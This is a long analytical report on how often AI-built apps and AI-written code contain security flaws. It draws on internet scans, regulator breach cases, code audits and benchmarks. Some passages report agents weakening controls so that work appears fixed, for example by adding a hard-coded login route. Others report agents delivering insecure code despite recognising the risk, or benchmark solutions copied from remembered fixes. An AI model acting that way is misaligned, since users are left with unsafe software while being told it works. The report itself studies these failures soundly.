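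Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026) started from 65,643 web addresses and kept only AI-built apps that store their data with Supabase, a hosted database service. The 98% in the title counts any app with at least one finding, however minor, and just over half of the 6,185 findings were graded "low" or "informational", the two lowest grades. A more useful figure is the 16% of apps (173) that had at least one flaw the firm rated critical. That percentage should be higher than in a scan of everything on a platform, because the sample excludes apps that work without a Supabase database, such as calculators and landing pages.

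### A missing sign-in and a check that always passed

To see what protection Grok adds on its own, Claroc's researchers had it build two apps with made-up data and published both with the default setting. For the first, a contact list, Grok created a database but no sign-in. Using a private browser window, the researchers could add a contact without identifying themselves, and the new entry then appeared for whoever opened the app next.

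The second app was a customer list for a sales team of four, almost the same as the salesperson's dashboard. It let people sign in with a Google or X account, and its code did check whether they belonged to the team. However, it added each person to the team before checking, so everyone who signed in passed. Using a Google account that nobody had invited, the researchers viewed every customer, edited one record and deleted another.

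The Hacker News reports that Grok added the sign-in unprompted, but KIberblick reports that the researchers requested it. If The Hacker News is right, a builder who never thought about access could end up with a sign-in page that only appears to provide protection.

In auditors' terms, the contact list lacks authentication, and the customer list has broken access control because it identifies visitors but then lets all of them in. The missing sign-in is easier to notice, since anyone who opens the link in a private window will see the contacts. The people most likely to test the customer list are the four members of the sales team, and they won't notice the faulty check because they can sign in and reach their customers just as they would if it worked. To find the flaw, an auditor would have to try an outsider's account or read the code closely enough to notice the order of the two steps.

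Melzer describes another control that only appears to protect data. Some ChatGPT Sites show a login form but include their data in the page's code, so a visitor's browser downloads all of it before the form appears. Anyone who inspects the code can read the data without logging in, but an employee who sees a password box has no reason to suspect this.

Such cases also make the totals harder to interpret. Every live Grok address in Claroc's count either returned the platform's sign-in error or went into the open group. An app that loads for everyone and then shows its own sign-in page would seem to belong in the open group, whether or not that sign-in works. The 35,578 may therefore include some apps whose data are safe. Errors in the other direction are also possible, because Claroc loaded only the first page of each app and could have missed records a click or two further in.

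The researchers rightly changed data only in their own two apps, and did not sign in to other people's apps or use any of the passwords they found. As a result, they could not determine how many of the open apps let visitors alter records, or how many sign-in pages have a check like the one on the customer list. Their two test apps prove that Grok can produce such faults, but estimating how often it does would require building many apps under controlled conditions or inspecting the code of real ones.

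### Open to the public, but not necessarily unapproved

A scan can show what a page exposes to the public, but not whether the organization approved the app. Red Access describes the apps it found as built without security or IT staff. That is surely correct for many of them, because a competent reviewer would be unlikely to have approved a timesheet that contained everyone's password. But a marketing department may have approved a landing page, and a head of sales may have approved a dashboard believing that only people with the link could open it. The only way to find out is to ask the organization, and none of the three firms has published results from doing so.

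The scans also miss most of the places where unsanctioned tools can run. A database on an employee's laptop and an app that opens only from inside the company's network have no public address. An automation that copies orders into a spreadsheet every night has no web page to load. Scans of particular platforms can also miss apps that people have moved to their own web addresses. A scan can find the salesperson's dashboard only because she used a platform that hosts apps under its own address. If she had asked a coding assistant for a program to run on the office computer, the customer list might be just as poorly protected, but outside researchers would not see it.

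For these reasons, the scans, like the surveys, can't establish what share of employees build unapproved software. But they do show that tools holding real company data are in use and open to strangers at organizations large enough to have security departments, which the surveys could not show.

The three firms' commercial interests affect some of their results more than others. Another researcher with the same list could repeat Claroc's count of open addresses. The severity ratings would be much harder to repeat, because the firm has not named the 30 other organizations, and "high or critical" is a judgement by a company that sells security for AI-built apps. Melzer says the real exposure is much larger than 12,830 sites but gives no estimate. The claim is very likely true, since the search took only ten minutes. The best corroboration comes from SpaceXSI, which had strong reason to dispute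 the findings but took the 24 staff apps offline without denying that they were its own and X's.

### Breaches that an authority examined or an organization acknowledged

Exposure means that outsiders could have read the data, but it is unknown whether anyone besides the researchers collected what was in the Grok apps. Under European data protection law, KIberblick explains, personal data in an open app already amount to a breach, even if nobody is known to have collected them. The responsible organization must assess the breach, and the deadline for notifying the regulator is 72 hours after the organization learns of it. Regulators and the organizations concerned have publicly described few of the exposures. The cases they did describe offer more information about what went wrong, though none establishes that an employee built a tool without permission.

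On 25 April 2026, a marketing email from the food company Bee Cheng Hiang exposed more than 95,000 customer email addresses. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) called it the first AI-related data breach reported to it. *Bee Cheng Hiang customers’ e-mail addresses exposed* (Chee, 2026) reports the regulator's finding that a single employee had used a generative AI tool to write the program that sent the emails. The prompt asked for a "mass e-mail using a local list" in batches, but did not ask for the program to hide recipients from one another. The program put 1,000 customers in each message, so each customer could see up to 999 other addresses.

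Moving a couple of brackets would have made the program send each customer a separate email. The employee tested the program but checked only the activity logs, which presumably showed emails going out as planned, and never looked at a test email as a customer would see it. The PDPC attributed the breach to human error and said that the AI tool had not malfunctioned. The tool did do what the prompt asked, but an experienced programmer given the same request would probably have known, without being told, that customers shouldn't see each other's addresses.

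It is doubtful that this program was an unsanctioned tool. The regulator said the company "had relied on a single employee" for the work, which suggests that the mailing was an ordinary assignment and that nobody was hiding it from IT. The company had never used an AI tool in its operations before. It had no policy on generative AI, and no supervisor checked the employee's work, so there was hardly an approval process to bypass. The case is best classed as AI-written code that the company accepted without review. It shows the harm that can result from skipping review, but it isn't evidence of employees breaking rules.

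The Singapore breach also differs from everything in the scans, because the program had no web page or sign-in and no internet scan could have found it. The company discovered the error itself, stopped the mailing, told the affected customers and corrected the code. The regulator had been notified by 27 April. There was no evidence that anyone misused the addresses. On 2 September the PDPC accepted a voluntary undertaking from the company, which now has at least two employees check every bulk email. The company also promised an independent technical review of AI-generated code that involves personal data, and said it would send test emails to dummy accounts before a real mailing, a check that would have revealed the error in April.

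In an earlier case before the same regulator, somebody did take data from an exposed database. PDPC's *Voluntary Undertaking by Stepup (Sup) Pte Ltd* describes an organization that had not properly configured the database rules that decide which rows each user may see, so anyone with a public key could view every table. The organization learned of this in June 2025, when an intruder posted the names, email addresses and schools of about 607 people in the organization's community channel on the chat service Discord. It then removed the public key and set up the missing rules.

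The regulator does not say who built Stepup's software, whether anyone had approved it or whether AI wrote any of it, so the case can't be counted as an AI-related breach. It is relevant because scanners look for the same kind of failure in AI-built apps, and because it confirms that people outside the security industry also find such databases. The organization had no data protection officer at the time, so a formal review of the database seems unlikely.

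The 24 apps from SpaceXSI and X come closer to the kind of tool that employees build for themselves. Staff are known to have built them, using their own group's product. The apps included a confidential onboarding plan for a new salesperson, a map of sales territories covering 594 accounts, and an advertising proposal to a US federal agency, which X had marked confidential. The access setting failed, and an outside firm discovered the problem. Whether managers had approved the apps is not public. The employer clearly wanted people to use Grok to build things, so the app builder was presumably an approved product, but that approval doesn't extend to everything staff make with it.

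Neither the company nor the person who built the Fortune 500 sales dashboard has been publicly named. The contents suggest that the builder worked in sales. They covered 207 meetings with prospective customers, including chief physicians and finance directors, with dates, outcomes and performance figures for individual sales staff. Sites on the platform start out private, so somebody had probably chosen to make the dashboard public. In *Программистов сократить, ChatGPT раздать менеджерам*, published on the Russian site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026) reports that Pluto found the dashboard and told the owner, who then restricted access. This closed the page to new visitors but could not remove any copies that earlier visitors had made.

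## Code audits of deployed applications built by AI

Auditors have to read the code of AI-built applications to learn how often they have faults like the one in Claroc's test customer list. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, audited the code of 200 live applications written almost entirely by AI. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, and 91% of the applications had at least one.

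### How the researchers identified AI authorship

Because developers don't label applications as vibe-coded, Deng and colleagues first searched GitHub, where programmers store and publish code, for traces of two products. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaves a settings folder in a project, and Lovable writes its own name into the page's hidden author field. The search returned 74,800 repositories, each containing a project's files and the history of changes to them. After removing tutorials, very large projects, and projects with fewer than 500 lines of code or fewer than ten saved changes, the team had 38,078 left.

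A coding agent's settings folder is weak evidence that the agent wrote the code. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) notes that an instruction file for a coding agent suggests that a project has adopted the agent but doesn't prove that it wrote the security-relevant code. Deng and colleagues therefore checked each repository's history of saved changes, or commits. Each commit carries an author's name and a message, and many coding agents sign theirs, for example by listing Claude as a co-author. An application qualified only if an AI had signed its first commit, at least 90% of all its commits and at least 90% of its lines of code. Of the 38,078 repositories, 9,041 qualified.

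This test shows who wrote the code but not whether anyone read it. An engineer who checks every line from Claude Code before accepting it would pass as easily as the salesperson, so some of the 9,041 applications may not be vibe-coded in the narrow sense. Careful reading was probably uncommon, though, since the median application had 8,254 lines and went from first commit to last in just over eight days.

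Web applications made up 96% of the collection, and 984 of them had a working public address. The 200 audited applications are a random sample of those 984.

### From 11,150 reports to 1,186 vulnerabilities

Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6) and GitHub Copilot (running GPT-5.3-Codex) each ran two separate audits of every application, one with OpenAI's security instructions and one with a popular collection of instructions that also uses static analysis tools. The 800 audits produced 11,150 reports of flaws, about 14 per audit.

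Many of these described the same flaw. With help from AI agents, the team merged the duplicates and checked the history to confirm that an AI had introduced each flaw. This left 2,125 candidates. For each one, a validation agent traced whether user input could reach the flaw, looked for safeguards along the way and tried to send a harmless probe to the live site. That reduced the list to 1,287. Two of the researchers then reviewed each remaining candidate independently and kept it only if both considered it exploitable, leaving a final 1,186.

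Of the merged candidates, 56% survived. The agent removed 838 of the other 939, and human reviewers removed the remaining 101. In an AI audit that nobody has validated, roughly four in ten distinct findings may fail a closer check.

The 56% is only a rough guide to the precision of a single audit. If all four auditors find the same real flaw and one also raises a false alarm, the merged list has one of each, a precision of 50%, even though three of the four audits contained no false alarms. A candidate can also fail because attackers can't currently reach it, though its owner might still want to fix it before the next change exposes it.

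The length of a report is an even worse guide to the number of real flaws. A single audit listed about 14 flaws on average, but all four audits of an application together yielded fewer than 11 distinct candidates, so individual reports evidently listed some flaws more than once. About six candidates per application turned out to be real.

The 970 issues that Waseem and colleagues' AI scanner reported were also unvalidated. The largest of their seven prototypes had about 6,000 lines, so the scanner reported at least 23 issues per thousand lines. Deng and colleagues confirmed 0.41 per thousand in live applications. The prototypes may well have been worse than the live applications, but a gap of more than fiftyfold must come largely from the lack of validation. The scanner also rated 801 of its issues as high severity and none as low, which is hard to believe of any real program.

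### Two checks for missed flaws

Validation removes false alarms but can't recover a flaw that every auditor missed. It can also discard real flaws, because the human reviewers saw only the candidates the validation agent passed. The team checked for missed flaws in two ways.

Two outside security researchers reviewed 20 of the repositories without seeing the audit reports, and everything they found was already on the team's list. From this, Deng and colleagues estimate a miss rate below 15%. They use a statistical rule of thumb that if 20 independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably no higher than 3/20, or 15%. Because each trial here is a repository, the result suggests that fewer than 15% of repositories contain a flaw that these reviewers would find and the audits would miss. It doesn't measure the share of all flaws that the audits missed. The paper also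 doesn't report how many flaws the reviewers found, and if there were only a few, the team's list could easily have included them all.

The other check used Juice Shop, an online shop that OWASP deliberately fills with known flaws. The audit method's recall was 95.7%, probably higher than it would be on ordinary applications, because solutions to Juice Shop's exercises are widely available online and the models may have learned them in training. Deng and colleagues answer that some of the flaws became public after the models' training ended, but they don't report a separate recall for those.

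Both checks also leave out flaws that depend on a rule outside the code, such as which of the salesperson's colleagues may see which discounts, so the count of 1,186 is best treated as a minimum for these 200 applications.

### What was wrong with the applications

Of the 200 applications, 182 had at least one vulnerability, and those 182 had a median of six vulnerabilities each. The researchers rated 65.77% of the vulnerabilities as critical or high severity and 9.36% as low, using OWASP's rating method, which still requires considerable judgement.

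Broken access control was the most common problem, with 339 vulnerabilities in 64% of the applications. Injection affected 54% and authentication failures 51.5%. On one healthcare provider's platform, broken access control exposed a large amount of customer information. Most access-control flaws (77%) were in server-side code, which a visitor's browser never receives, so an internet scan that loads an app's first page would miss many of them.

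The 64% is 17 times OWASP's figure for access-control flaws, but this doesn't show that AI-built applications are 17 times worse, because OWASP's figure comes mostly from automated tests, while Deng and colleagues checked their results by hand. They include OWASP's figures only for reference and warn against direct comparison.

Smaller applications had fewer vulnerabilities each, but more for their size:

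| Lines of code | Applications | Vulnerabilities per application | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5,000 | 15 | 2.13 | 0.85 |
| 5,000 to 8,000 | 78 | 4.31 | 0.67 |
| 8,000 to 20,000 | 83 | 6.28 | 0.53 |
| Over 20,000 | 24 | 12.38 | 0.22 |

At these rates, a company with ten tools of 2,500 lines each would have about 21 vulnerabilities, while 25,000 lines of a very large application would contain five or six. A likely reason is that even a tiny application needs a sign-in, a database and rules about who sees what, and mistakes there do the most harm. However, the top row covers only 15 applications with 32 vulnerabilities in total, so one or two unusually bad applications could have noticeably raised its density.

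### Eight ways the flaws got in

Two of the researchers read the code, commit history and comments around each vulnerability and labelled how it arose. They settled on eight failure modes.

More than half of the vulnerabilities, 658, came from breaking what the paper calls hidden security rules, which are requirements that any safe program has to meet but that the user never mentioned. One application wrote a response from an outside service directly into a web page without neutralizing any code it might contain, which allowed cross-site scripting. The page looked normal, so nobody had a reason to ask for a fix.

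In another 174 cases, the insecure choice was deliberate because the application only had to work as a demonstration. One application stored users' access tokens in the browser after "encrypting" them with base64, a standard encoding that anyone can reverse. A comment in the code described this as suitable for a demo, but the application was live.

Incomplete change propagation, which accounted for 110 vulnerabilities, happens when an agent adds a safeguard in one place but not in others that need it. In the paper's example, the agent added a key check to a new group of functions but left 11 older ones open. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that agents' new code can be drastically less secure when the project's existing code is insecure, so agents may also repeat old mistakes in new features.

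Function-fix side effects, in which the agent fixes a visible failure by weakening a security control, account for 100. When one application's sign-in service returned an error, the agent created a second login route with a hard-coded username and password, so the problem appeared to the user to be solved.

Another 72 vulnerabilities depended on a step that the agent left to the user. One application exported database backups into the project folder, and the user had to exclude them from publication. A professional developer would probably have known to check for this, but the user didn't exclude them, and the backups, which included names, email addresses and scrambled passwords, went into a public repository.

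The 50 forgotten obligations are tasks that the agent marked as unfinished and never returned to. One sign-in route checked only the email address, so anyone who knew a user's email address could sign in as that user. The agent had left a TODO comment there about adding the password check once the database had a password field. The researchers rated 90% of these vulnerabilities as critical or high severity.

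Thirteen cases came from hallucination, where the code relies on something that doesn't exist. One program called an encryption function that its programming library has never had. The program's error handling suppressed the resulting error, so it went on storing secrets without effective encryption. Most such mistakes stop a program from working and so get fixed early, which would explain the low count.

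Only nine vulnerabilities came from insecure instructions that the agent followed. One project's instruction file called for putting an OpenAI access key in the published code, protected only by a Caesar cipher, which shifts each character by a place or two.

The count of nine is almost certainly too low, as Deng and colleagues acknowledge, because they could see only instructions saved in the project's files, not requests typed into a chat. Some of the 658 flaws classed under hidden security rules could therefore have started with a user asking for something unsafe. Forgotten tasks are also hard to recognize unless the agent left a note about them.

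### Prompts and setups that reduced the flaws

To learn what might have prevented these vulnerabilities, Deng and colleagues replayed 70 of them, covering every failure mode except hallucination. They restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, asked an agent for the same feature again and checked whether the flaw came back. They tried eight setups, each three times, for 1,680 runs in all. The baseline used GPT-5.6-Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model, and a short prompt of the kind a non-expert would write. Every other setup changed one thing:

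| Change from the baseline | Runs in which the flaw returned (of 210) |
|---|---|
| Prompt says the code should be ready for production | 23 (11.0%) |
| Agent has additional security instructions | 25 (11.9%) |
| Prompt asks for well-structured code | 48 (22.9%) |
| Prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 50 (23.8%) |
| No change | 54 (25.7%) |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6-Sol) | 55 (26.2%) |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6-Luna) | 83 (39.5%) |
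| Detailed prompt with technical instructions | 96 (45.7%) |

The researchers chose these flaws because they had already occurred, and some were presumably chance mistakes that the original model would also have avoided on a second attempt. The baseline's 25.7% therefore doesn't mean that newer models avoid three quarters of the old mistakes. Comparisons between setups are safer, but only where the difference is large. The stronger model and the baseline differ by a single run, and asking the agent to review its own changes prevented only four.

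Saying in the prompt that the code should be ready for production, which requires no technical knowledge, more than halved the rate. For hidden security rules, the most common failure mode, the rate fell from 24.2% to 6.1%. The additional security instructions had a similar overall effect but made no difference to forgotten obligations. Both results cover only the 70 target flaws, so a prompt that prevented one of them could have led to another flaw outside that set.

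The detailed technical prompt did the most harm. From the agents' logs, Deng and colleagues concluded that the agent followed the specification more literally and had less room for its own judgement about security. This seems to conflict with Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, an April 2026 account of research on vulnerabilities in AI-written code, which recommends more detailed instructions. The kind of detail probably explains the difference. Andročec (2026), in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, had Claude Code build six web applications twice, once from a plain description and once with a list of security requirements added. The plain versions had 51 confirmed flaws, 13 of them rated critical or high, while the versions with the list had 24, none rated critical or high. The test was small, with one attempt per version, but it suggests that details about security help even if other details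 do not.

For 22% of the combinations of flaw and setup, three identical runs did not all give the same result, so a company can't approve a prompt once and trust whatever code it produces.

In 90 of the 434 runs where the flaw returned, the agent explicitly acknowledged the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or comment instead of a fix. A programmer can make some use of a warning, but the salesperson might not understand it, and she already has a working dashboard.

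### How far the results carry over to internal tools

Deng and colleagues studied public code from Claude Code and Lovable users, and the 200 applications they audited were all live on the open internet. They don't say how many of these served people inside one organization. The main patterns held for the Claude Code and Lovable projects separately, which is some evidence that they aren't specific to one product.

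People who publish on GitHub probably know more about software than the salesperson does, so her dashboard could be worse than theirs. But if a tool opens only from inside the company's network, far fewer people can exploit the same broken access control. The selection rules also exclude the smallest programs, and a dashboard built in an afternoon might have fewer than ten commits or no commit history at all.

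*Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) is more relevant to the many internal tools that aren't web applications. It tested scripts that three AI platforms wrote in response to the kind of request a non-expert would make, for work that involved files, email servers and web addresses. It found 17 classes of vulnerability, nine of which appeared in code from all three platforms. One of these nine was path traversal, in which a crafted file name gives access to files outside the intended folder. However, the scripts came from an experiment and weren't in use at work.

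The biggest gap is that Deng and colleagues audited no applications written by people, so the 91% can't show that AI writes worse code than people do. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) criticizes an earlier study of AI-written files on GitHub for not comparing each file with human code that does the same job. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) did make a matched comparison, and found that the security differences between likely AI code and human code depended on the programming language. The evidence on secrets left in code is less favourable to AI. IBM cites a 2026 report in which commits made with Claude Code exposed secrets more than twice as often as commits by humans alone. The report is by GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting such secrets, and the difference may partly reflect the kinds of project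 people use Claude Code for.

Studies that count individual changes report much more reassuring figures than the 91%. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) ran a static analysis tool over 675 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and found that 15.4% introduced at least one issue. In *The Quiet Contributions* (2026), a study of AI-written pull requests that drew no discussion, 98.53% caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities. These results are compatible with a very high rate for whole applications. If each change had an independent 5% chance of adding a flaw, an application built from 25 changes would have a 72% chance of containing at least one. Pull requests also usually go to existing projects where someone is in charge of accepting them, and nobody has that role for the dashboard.

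### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

*Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker run by Georgia Tech's SSLab, works back from known vulnerabilities to the tool that wrote the code. By 24 March 2026, the lab had scanned 46,831 security advisories (published notices of vulnerabilities) going back to May 2025 and linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools, 43 of them critical or high severity.

According to its methodology page, the Vibe Security Radar starts with the commit that fixed a vulnerability. Software searches the project's history for the commit that introduced the faulty lines and checks that commit for the signatures of 40 AI tools. If it finds one, a language model judges whether the commit caused the vulnerability.

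The 78 cases found among 46,831 advisories are a lower bound, so they don't show that AI causes only 0.2% of vulnerabilities. Only 24% of the advisories came with a fix, and the researchers had nothing to trace for the rest. The count also misses AI-written code that carries no signature. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, who works on the tracker, described the count at the time, 74, as a lower bound and not a ratio. He gave the example of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent with more than 300 advisories. It appears to be heavily vibe-coded, but most traces of AI are gone from its history, and the team could confirm only about 20 cases.

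Those 20 or so cases also make up roughly a quarter of the 74, which makes the trend harder to interpret. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* gives six cases for January 2026, 15 for February and 35 for March. Georgia Tech counted about 18 across all the 2025 months it covered. Growing use of AI surely explains part of the rise, but a burst of advisories from one popular project could also explain a good part of it. The ranking of tools is no more reliable. Claude Code and Copilot make up most of the cases, partly because they leave the clearest signatures, according to Zhao.

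Tracing a flaw to its origin can go wrong even where signatures exist. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) calls automatic attribution unreliable because attribution tools blame the lines that a fix touches and have difficulty identifying the commit that introduced the flaw. Missing access checks are likely to be especially hard to trace, since the fix may only add new lines, leaving no faulty old line to blame.

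Some published vulnerabilities are not real. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 vulnerability records from a single GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The invented records still reached the US government's official database. The Georgia Tech count should be fairly well protected against such records because it requires a fix, and people have little reason to fix a flaw that doesn't exist.

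Published vulnerability records are a poor measure of how many applications are affected. Deng and colleagues cite one record from 2025, CVE-2025-48757, for inadequate database access rules in sites generated by Lovable, while Waseem and colleagues cite a count of more than 170 misconfigured Lovable applications. The tracker also leaves out closed-source code and anything without a public fix, which excludes nearly all internal tools.

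## Experiments on how often AI-written code is vulnerable

Code auditors examine whatever people happened to build, and rarely know what those people asked the AI for. In an experiment, researchers choose the requests, give the same ones to several models and test every answer the same way. The better experiments run both a functional test, which checks that the program does what was requested, and a security test, which checks whether someone can misuse it.

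The two results can differ because the tests check different behavior. If the salesperson asks for a button that downloads a customer's contract, a functional test requests a contract and checks that the right file arrives. A security test requests a file from outside the contracts folder and checks that the program refuses. A program that returns any file on request passes the first test and fails the second. The salesperson uses the button only to get contracts, so she could use it for years without noticing the flaw.

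### Features that programmers first got wrong

SusVibes, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems) that first appeared in December 2025, applies both tests to coding agents. To build it, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, started from more than 20,000 changes that had fixed security flaws in open-source software. For each suitable change, they went back to the version before the fix and had one AI agent delete the flawed feature and another write a request for it that didn't mention security. The agent under test then had to write the feature again inside the project, which averaged 236,000 lines of code.

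The security tests came from the original fixes, and the flawed version had to fail them while the repaired version had to pass. The researchers checked by hand that each test would accept a safe solution that differed from the original fix, rewrote some that wouldn't, and reduced the set from 200 tasks to 186. The remaining tasks cover 79 types of weakness in 100 Python projects. On average, a task has 67 functional tests but only 3.5 security tests, all aimed at the historical flaw, so a solution that passes may still contain other flaws.

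The team ran Claude 4 Sonnet, Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro in three agent frameworks, which are programs that let a model read files, edit them and run code. Each of the 12 combinations had one attempt per task. Claude 4 Sonnet in the SWE-agent framework produced the most working solutions, succeeding on 106 of the 186 tasks, but only 22 of those solutions were secure and the other 84 (79%) were vulnerable. Across the 12 combinations, between 59% and 86% of working solutions were vulnerable. The overall share was 76%, consistent with the researchers' summary of over 70%.

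In one vulnerable solution, for the website-building toolkit Django, the agent wrote a function that checked passwords correctly but replied immediately when an account had no usable password. The safe version does extra work in that case so that every reply takes about the same time. Without it, an outsider could time the replies to learn which usernames exist. That is a problem for a public site with a million accounts, but it hardly matters for a dashboard with twelve known users, so the SusVibes failure rate includes some flaws that an auditor of internal tools might reasonably ignore.

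The results suggest that models better at getting features to work don't necessarily write more secure code. On the tasks that all four models solved, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved the fewest overall, had the highest share of secure solutions, at 30.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet had the lowest, at 18.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro never solved more than 37 tasks in any framework, so this comparison covers a few dozen tasks at most and the exact ranking means little.

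### Telling the agent what to avoid

The agents' instructions in the main runs already included a general reminder to consider security. Zhao and colleagues then tried two stronger instructions with Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent. In one, the agent received the full list of weakness types and had to pick the relevant ones before writing code. In the other, the researchers told it which weakness the task was about.

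| Instruction | Worked | Worked and secure | Vulnerable share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Agent picks the likely weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% | 71% |
| Agent is told the weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% | 73% |

Naming the weakness for the agent made only six more of the 186 features secure, and with one attempt per task, some of that gain could be luck. When the agent had to identify the weakness itself, it listed about seven types per task, although most tasks had only one. It still missed a third of the correct types on the tasks it then solved securely. It also got 13 fewer features working, perhaps because it focused on security and neglected the rest of the request.

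These small gains seem to conflict with the replay by Deng and colleagues, in which security instructions more than halved how often known flaws returned. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* also cites an experiment by Bruni and colleagues in which starting the prompt with a short passage about security reduced vulnerabilities in GPT-4o's code by up to 56%. A likely explanation is that Deng and colleagues compared their instructions with the kind of prompt a non-expert would write, whereas the SusVibes agents already had a reminder, and the first reminder may provide most of the benefit. The SusVibes tasks are probably also harder, since a human programmer had already made a mistake on each one.

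### Results with models released in 2026

Endor Labs, a company that sells code security products, has rerun SusVibes with newer agents. According to its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026), the company uses 200 tasks, leaves some out of the score because it considers their security tests too strict, and gives no credit for solutions that an agent copied or remembered from the published fix. Its figures are therefore best compared with one another, not with those of Zhao and colleagues. The first three rows below come from the June leaderboard. The last three come from two September reports on the newest models, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) and *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026).

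| Agent and model | Worked | Worked and secure | Vulnerable share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 87% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 86% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 80% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

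Measured this way, the gap has narrowed a good deal. The vulnerable share of working solutions fell from 87% with Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, to 57% with Fable 5.1. However, the newer model gets nearly twice as many features working, so the number that worked but were vulnerable rose from about 39 per 100 tasks to about 50. Someone who keeps every working feature would end up with many more secure features than in 2025 and also more vulnerable ones.

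The correction for remembered fixes matters a great deal for some models. Before Endor Labs applied it, 46.4% of Opus 5's solutions worked and were secure, and afterwards 32.4%. The historical fixes are public, so a model may have seen them in training. Nobody has published a fix for the salesperson's dashboard, which makes the corrected figure the better guide to her case. The correction depends on a language model's judgement of each suspicious solution, but GPT-6 Astra reached a similar score with no confirmed cheating at all. (The September post on Astra gives Fable 5.1 a score of 36.9%, a difference of about one task.)

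In a July 2026 test described in Lagonsin (2026), *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, the researcher Ilya Kabanov gave four recent models 200 tasks from two established benchmarks. The models solved 83–95% of the tasks, compared with 44–61% for an earlier generation, but only 24–36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw being tested. These ranges imply that between 57% and 75% of each model's working answers were vulnerable. The security company Checkmarx paid for the work but said it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions.

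When 57% of solutions are vulnerable, they are in one respect harder to handle than if all of them were, because someone has to find out which ones are secure. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, estimates that reading all of Fable 5.1's solutions would take about $7,800 of reviewers' time. Generating them cost $672. Haynes works for Endor Labs, which wants to sell companies a cheaper way to check code, but reviewers do have to read the secure solutions along with the rest.

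### Veracode's repeated test

Veracode, which sells code scanning tools, has run a simpler experiment repeatedly since July 2025. Models complete short coding tasks (80 in most rounds) in Java, JavaScript, C# and Python, and Veracode checks the code for four kinds of flaw. The prompts include nothing about security. In the first report, Veracode (2025) found that AI-written code introduced a vulnerability in 45% of cases, a figure journalists and security firms have quoted ever since.

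The test does not check whether the code works. Veracode (2026) reports that nearly 100% of the answers compile, which means only that a computer can turn them into runnable programs. They may still do the wrong thing, so the 45% can't be compared directly with the SusVibes shares, which count only solutions that passed functional tests.

The average also combines sharply different pass rates. The 2025 rates below come from ITPro's *Researchers tested over 100 leading AI models on coding tasks*, and the 2026 rates come from Vonk (2026), *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*.

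| Flaw | Passed in 2025 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 85.6% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 80.4% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 13.5% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12% | 12.6% |

The models usually avoid the first two flaws but introduce the other two. Veracode's headline figure for flawed AI-written code would have been about 20% if it had set only SQL injection tasks, and 88% if it had set only log injection tasks. The 45% therefore depends at least as much on the mix of tasks as on the models.

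Log injection happens when a program writes a user's text to its log, the running record of events, without filtering it, which lets someone forge entries. Modern web toolkits often apply a standard remedy for cross-site scripting by default, but Vonk explains that preventing log injection requires following the text through the whole program to see where it ends up. That may be why only the cross-site scripting score has started to change. Cross-site scripting matters more for a small dashboard, since many such tools don't keep a log that anyone reads.

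In October 2026, Veracode (2026) announced the first meaningful gain since the series began, with an average pass rate of 62%, up from about 55% in its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) and 56% in July. Vonk, a blogger who builds his own site with Claude Code, checked the arithmetic and could not reconcile the figures. The 18 models' scores average 62%, but the scores for the four flaw types average 50.4%. An uneven number of tasks per flaw type could explain that difference. But no flaw type improved by more than three points, so the overall rate could not have risen by six unless the mix of tasks changed.

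So either the mix of tasks changed or the figures cover different sets of models. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) provides some evidence that the models differ, since it describes the 56% as an average over more than 100 models tested in four years. Comparing 18 recent models with that average would overstate how much has changed since July.

The top score in Veracode's tests rose by one percentage point in a year, from 72% for GPT-5 Mini in November 2025 (Veracode, 2025) to 73% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol. Veracode's claim that 73% broke a previous high of 68% therefore also needs correcting.

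Veracode's business benefits when AI-written code looks unsafe, and Vonk notes that its October post recommends combining a mid-priced model with a Veracode scanner. The company also chooses the tasks and judges the answers. But its overall finding that models produce runnable code far more often than safe code agrees with SusVibes, whose authors are mostly university researchers and whose tests anyone can run.

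### Nine office scripts and an AI reviewer

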